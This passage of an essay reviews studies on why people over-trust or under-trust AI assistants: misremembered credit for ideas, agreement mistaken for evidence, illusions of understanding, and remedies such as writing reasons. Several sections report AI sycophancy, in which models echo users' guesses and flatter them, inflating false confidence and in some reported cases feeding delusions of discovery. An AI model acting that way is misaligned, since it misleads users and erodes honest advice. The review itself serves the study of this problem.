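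A small team could run an even easier test during its ordinary work. Before asking an AI about a problem, a researcher writes down their best guess at the answer and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they think silently for ten minutes; if tails, they spend ten minutes writing a full brief. They then record a new guess before sending anything to the AI. Once the team knows the real answer, a colleague who doesn't know how the coin landed grades both guesses. If ten researchers each did this for 20 problems, the team could detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations from the 200 results, as long as the results from each person weren't too alike.

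The extra thinking time is the same either way, so a larger improvement after writing would be a benefit of putting the problem into words, measured on real problems before any AI has replied. The estimate would probably be a little low, because writing down the first guess already involves some verbalization. The method also needs problems that eventually have an answer, so it would suit a training run that keeps failing much better than an argument about a future system's possible goals.

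## Whether crediting the AI with one's own reasoning leads to over-trust

Researchers can also misjudge where their own good ideas came from. Suppose someone types out a puzzling result for an assistant and works out the cause before pressing Enter. They send the message anyway, the reply restates the cause more clearly, and they remember the AI as having helped. After a dozen such exchanges, they think of the assistant as good at diagnosis. When they then ask it about a statistical method they have never used, they accept whatever it says, even though this time they have no reasoning of their own to add.

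Crediting the AI with one's own reasoning may lead to over-trust, which means relying on an AI system more than its reliability on the task warrants. The argument depends on four claims: writing to the AI improves the person's reasoning, the person credits the AI with the improvement, this raises their trust in the AI, and they extend that trust to questions where they can't do the reasoning themselves. No study appears to have tested all four in the same people. The first is plausible for problems solved step by step and for explaining established material, though nobody knows how large the benefit is in research, and the other three need separate evidence.

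### Who gets the credit

The second link requires people to give away credit they have earned. Much of the evidence shows them taking credit they haven't.

Skulmowski (2024), in *Placebo or Assistant?*, an essay on generative AI and learning, warns that people working with AI may lose track of how much they contributed. In the placebo effect the essay describes, people overestimate their own ability during or after AI help, so they credit themselves with the AI's work. This is the opposite of crediting the AI with one's own reasoning, so it doesn't support the idea that doing so leads to over-trust. The sham AI experiments are consistent with either error, because someone who thinks they did better with the AI switched on could be overestimating the AI or themselves.

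*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, that used logic problems like those on the American law school admission test. People with access to a language model did better but overestimated their scores by about four points. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) cites research that found writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator. But what writers disclose may differ from what they believe, since admitting to AI help can be embarrassing.

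A memory experiment by Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), *The AI Memory Gap*, comes closer to the question. The 184 participants gave five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. For half the problems, they had to take the ideas from a chatbot. They then expanded every idea into a sentence, using the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each underlying idea alone or with AI support.

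| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| Person | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | Person | 38% |

The argument depends on the second row, which covers ideas that people had themselves and the AI wrote up. People were wrong about the source of these ideas more than a third of the time. They failed to recognize only about 5% of the sentences, so in most of the errors they must have credited the AI with their own idea. A researcher is in a similar position when an AI turns their half-formed explanation into a tidy paragraph.

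But the opposite error was more common. When people wrote up the AI's idea, they got its source wrong 62% of the time. At these rates, a typical participant would claim about 24 of the 40 ideas as their own, when only 20 were. In the two mixed cases, participants' confidence averaged about 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

Recalling who thought of "eco-friendly materials" is easier than judging who worked out why an experiment failed. Each idea in the study came from one source or the other by design, whereas real collaborators influence each other. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces each requirement in a conversation to whoever proposed or prompted it. In 638 real chatbot conversations, people did 75–89% of the work of shaping the goals, depending on the kind of task, and the AI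 did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. But people often thought of a new requirement only after seeing what the AI had produced, and there may be no right answer about who deserves credit for a requirement like that.

In a second part of the study, ten people planned a trip with an AI and rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, before and after seeing the tool's analysis. After seeing it, they lowered their own credit for carrying out the plan by 1.8 points and raised the AI's by 0.5. For shaping the goals, they raised their own credit by 0.2 and lowered the AI's by 0.4. So they had mostly taken too much credit for the AI's work, and perhaps given the AI a little too much credit for their own thinking. With ten people, the smaller shifts are very weak evidence, and the tool's figures may have biased the second ratings toward them.

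The clearest case of giving AI too much credit concerns time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as sums, summaries and spell-checking. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions for working alone were about right, but they expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. The developers in METR's study also overestimated their speed with AI.

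Part of the explanation may be that work with AI feels easier. In a companion study with 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), the same team found that AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale without saving time overall. People may mistake ease for speed, which is different from mistaking their own reasoning for the AI's. The tasks left little room for the second mistake, because typing a prompt like "What is 27+56" doesn't help a person work out the answer.

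The second link therefore has partial support at best. People sometimes credit an AI with their own ideas, but they more often claim the AI's ideas as their own. None of the experiments reviewed here covers ideas that came to someone while writing a prompt.

### From credit to trust

In their third study, Yu's team randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to think it was faster. So within a single session, using AI can lead people to use it more and judge its benefits less accurately. The team didn't ask participants whether their own thinking or the AI's had solved the first two tasks, so the effect could be habit rather than misplaced credit.

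If misplaced credit builds trust, trust should grow with apparently good experiences. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested how people learn whom to trust. Participants answered 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. In the early conversations, some of the AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one.

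When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive. People who never learn whether the advice was right apparently can't tell a perfect adviser from a very poor one, even after several conversations.

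Trust also started high, rather than building up as in the chain, and fell only when people saw that the assistant had been wrong. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65%. If people already trust AI this much when they first use it, misplaced credit can't raise their trust much.

Crediting the AI with one's own reasoning could still stop trust from falling. Suppose an assistant gives a researcher a muddled diagnosis, and the researcher fixes it while typing a reply. If the researcher remembers the conversation as a success, the assistant's error won't make them more careful. This hypothesis fits the results better than the original one, but it is also untested.

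The evidence that trust leads to reliance is only correlational. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its recommendations (r = 0.425). But the correlation was negative within several of the study's conditions, so the overall figure is hard to interpret. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed it. That would fit the idea that crediting an assistant with one's own reasoning leads to reliance, since crediting it with good reasoning is a judgment about its competence. In both studies, however, people may have trusted the AI more because they agreed with it.

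Nobody seems to have tested the last link in the chain, in which trust spreads from questions people can reason about to ones they can't. An experiment could give one group of biologists an assistant that only rephrases what they write about biology, then have it advise both them and a second group of biologists, who had not used it before, on tax law. If the chain is right, the first group should follow the tax advice more often.

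### Agreement that adds no evidence

Someone who claims all the credit for the reasoning could still over-trust an assistant just because it agrees with them. This explanation doesn't depend on the second link, and the evidence for it is better.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who can't check an adviser's answers judge the adviser by whether they agree, and give agreement more weight when they are confident. If I'm certain the answer is A and you say B, I conclude that you are unreliable. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard the opinions of virtual advisers with recorded human voices. Even without feedback, people could tell better advisers from worse ones.

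The method works because the advisers in that experiment judged independently. Suppose a researcher is right on 70% of some yes-or-no questions and an independent adviser is right on 80%. They agree 62% of the time, because both are right on 56% of the questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2). An assistant that repeats the researcher's view agrees 100% of the time but is right on only 70% of the questions. Judged by agreement, the assistant looks much better than the more accurate adviser. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advisers' judgments depend on the participants' own, and without feedback people's trust became distorted, as this reasoning predicts.

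People may also check an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research that found this. So researchers can accept a bad argument for a view they already hold.

Language models often echo their users. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that this sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly logical person with no wish to be proved right. Suppose a researcher thinks that explanations A and B for a failed training run are equally likely. They tentatively settle on A, mention it to an assistant, and ask for similar cases. A certain kind of case is four times as likely to turn up if A is true as if B is true, so one such case should raise the researcher's confidence in A from 50% to 80%, a second to 94%, and a third to over 98%.

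That calculation is correct only if the assistant picked the cases without regard to what the researcher had said. If it picked them because they fit A, they are no evidence for A. A colleague who had mentioned B would have received the opposite cases and become just as sure of B. In symbols, if *h* is an explanation, *d*₀ the original evidence and *d*₁ what the assistant adds, then

*average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)*

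The average is over many people who start with the same evidence and mention each explanation in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Each person grows more certain, but the group gets no closer to the truth, because the assistant's examples only reflect the beliefs people brought to it.

In the experiment, participants worked on a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and received further examples from a chatbot over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Of the 557 people recruited, 504 gave a final guess. The last column of the table gives the average change in people's confidence that their guess was right, on a scale from 0 to 100.

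| How the examples were chosen | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When GPT-5.1 had no instructions on how to choose examples, it had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, and almost all of them were wrong. People shown random examples, chosen without regard to their guesses, did far better.

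The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between examples that fit the guess (8.4%) and examples that contradicted it (14.1%) could be due to chance. The task took about five minutes and had no real consequences. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and newer models may choose examples differently.

Other experiments link agreement to trust more directly. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study in which Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with an agreeable model made people more certain of their attitudes and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and the model's answers as better. In another study, by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted agreeable models more and thought them less biased. This may explain why Skulmowski's placebo effect and over-trust can occur together. Flattery can lead people to overrate both themselves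 and the AI, because crediting one more doesn't require crediting the other less. In Jones's experiments, flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

In the worst cases, people become convinced that they have made a great discovery. Batista and Griffiths say that users often report this after conversations lasting hours or days, and cite a discussion on Reddit and a *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers "sent spiraling". Such accounts don't show how common the experience is, or whether the chatbot started the belief or only reinforced it. But they fit the formal argument, since the user supplies the theory, the chatbot supplies examples and praise, and each reply feels like another independent opinion. Someone without training in the field also cannot tell that the theory fails.

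Professional researchers should be better protected against over-trust, at least when an experiment can prove them wrong. Theorists in conceptual alignment research are in much the same position as Jones's participants who got no feedback.

### Feeling that one has understood

People can also rely too much on an AI because they overrate their own grasp of its answer. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested whether making people do more of the thinking would help. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to one of four chatbots. The first gave full answers, as chatbots usually do. The second asked users to explain its answer in their own words and corrected them. The third offered counterarguments and questions about tempting wrong answers, and the fourth gave hints instead of solutions.

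Each student used the chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded out of 3 for the concept and 4 for the puzzle.

Students who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 and scored 1.90. Those who explained it back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary chatbot's users rated themselves at 91 and scored 63, a gap of 28 points, while the explainers rated themselves at 83 and scored 79, a gap of 4. The conversion is rough because a self-rating of 5 doesn't have to mean full marks.

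Score differences on the concept task were not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. On the puzzle, only the students who got hints clearly beat the ordinary chatbot's users (d = 1.14), and the results for explaining and counterarguments were suggestive at best. Students could skip the counterarguments, and they answered fewer than a third of the accompanying questions. The comparison was also not quite fair, because the three special chatbots gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes.

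Explaining probably narrowed the gap between confidence and understanding, and the evidence that counterarguments did so is weaker. Neither changed students' trust in the system, which they rated about the same in all four groups. If doing more of the thinking themselves leads people to give the AI extra credit and therefore trust it more, the explainers should have trusted their chatbot more. Their similar ratings are only weak evidence against this, because a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

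### Writing first, asking afresh and giving reasons

Writing down one's own answer before asking seems an obvious precaution. It leaves a record of who had the idea, which memory evidently doesn't provide. It may also make people harder to sway. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. Confidence could therefore protect people from the AI's mistakes or keep them from accepting its corrections, depending on whether it is justified.

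Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't protect people from over-trust when the AI agrees with them. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people whose first answer matched the AI's suggestion almost never changed their minds, and they tended to become more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the AI had seen their answer. Suppose a researcher who is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions consults an independent assistant that is right 80% of the time. They will both be right 56% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is about 90%. If the assistant only repeats the researcher's answer, the chance is still 70%.

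It therefore makes sense to keep the answer out of the prompt, or to put the question to a fresh session that hasn't seen it. Nobody seems to have tested fresh sessions directly. The nearest study is *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which gave people a second opinion on an AI's recommendation and told them it came from other people or from another AI. Second opinions reduced over-reliance, but those attributed to another AI made no significant difference when they mostly agreed with the first.

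A fresh session of the same model may well be that exception. It doesn't know the user's view, but it has the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. A different company's model might be more independent, though it has probably learned from much of the same text. The wording of the question matters too. Batista and Griffiths cite research on web searches in which people who suspected that caffeine was harmful looked for "caffeine health risks" and got results that supported their suspicion. A researcher who opens a new session and types "Why do large batches hurt this model?" has already revealed the answer they suspect, which they could avoid by asking "What could explain these six results?"

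When second opinions often contradicted the AI, people relied on it less, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

Asking people to justify their decisions has the best evidence of all the remedies. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an illogical reading of possible results. All 129 students in the main comparison decided on each suggestion separately, and half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

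| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who gave reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion out of four and no fewer sound ones. The result matters because a remedy that made people reject everything would also have reduced their acceptance of flawed advice. Here people became better at telling good suggestions from bad. (The difference in the last row could be chance.)

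Here too, people put their thoughts into words, but they do it after the AI replies, and it improves their judgment of the reply, which is what over-trust harms. Time may account for part of the improvement, as it does with self-explanation. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons typically spent about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two for the others.

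Many of the reasons were thin, however. Students accepted flawed suggestions for reasons such as "it's reasonable" or, about the invented theory, "extra evidence always nice". Some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Even when they had to give reasons, students accepted two in five flawed suggestions. Having to give a reason can make people use knowledge they already have, but they still need to look up a reference to find out that it doesn't exist. For a researcher outside their own field, a better rule might be to accept a claim only after checking one thing that would be false if the claim were wrong.

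### When the AI deserves the credit

All of these remedies guard against trusting an AI too much. A researcher who has taken Dan Q's story to heart could make the opposite mistake and treat a strong model as a rubber duck, writing careful prompts, skimming the replies, and crediting every success to their own clear thinking.

Current models often contribute reasoning that the person did not supply. Nobody was thinking aloud to the agents that outdid the human researchers in Anthropic's April study, and Gowers could not have supplied a lemma he had never heard of. The evidence on credit also suggests that many people readily claim the AI's ideas. Someone who remembers the AI's best suggestions as their own will underestimate what it can do, and may give it only trivial work.

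Trusting an assistant too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much. A researcher who is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions would get 10 fewer right by always following an assistant that is right on 60, but would miss out on 20 correct answers by ignoring one that is right on 90. In Jones's experiments without feedback, an assistant with a perfect record had no extra influence, so people can fail to recognize a good adviser as easily as a bad one.

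Trust in an AI should depend on how often it is right on the kind of question at hand. Credit for a past idea is only indirect evidence of that, and people remember badly who deserved it. A researcher can get more direct evidence with little effort. After solving a problem in conversation with an assistant, they can give a new session the original data and question, without the later reasoning, and repeat this a few times because answers vary. If the model usually finds the solution, it deserves more trust on such problems, even if the researcher got there first. If it never does, the researcher probably contributed more to the original solution than it seemed, and they should be slower to accept the assistant's answer to a similar problem that they can't solve themselves.
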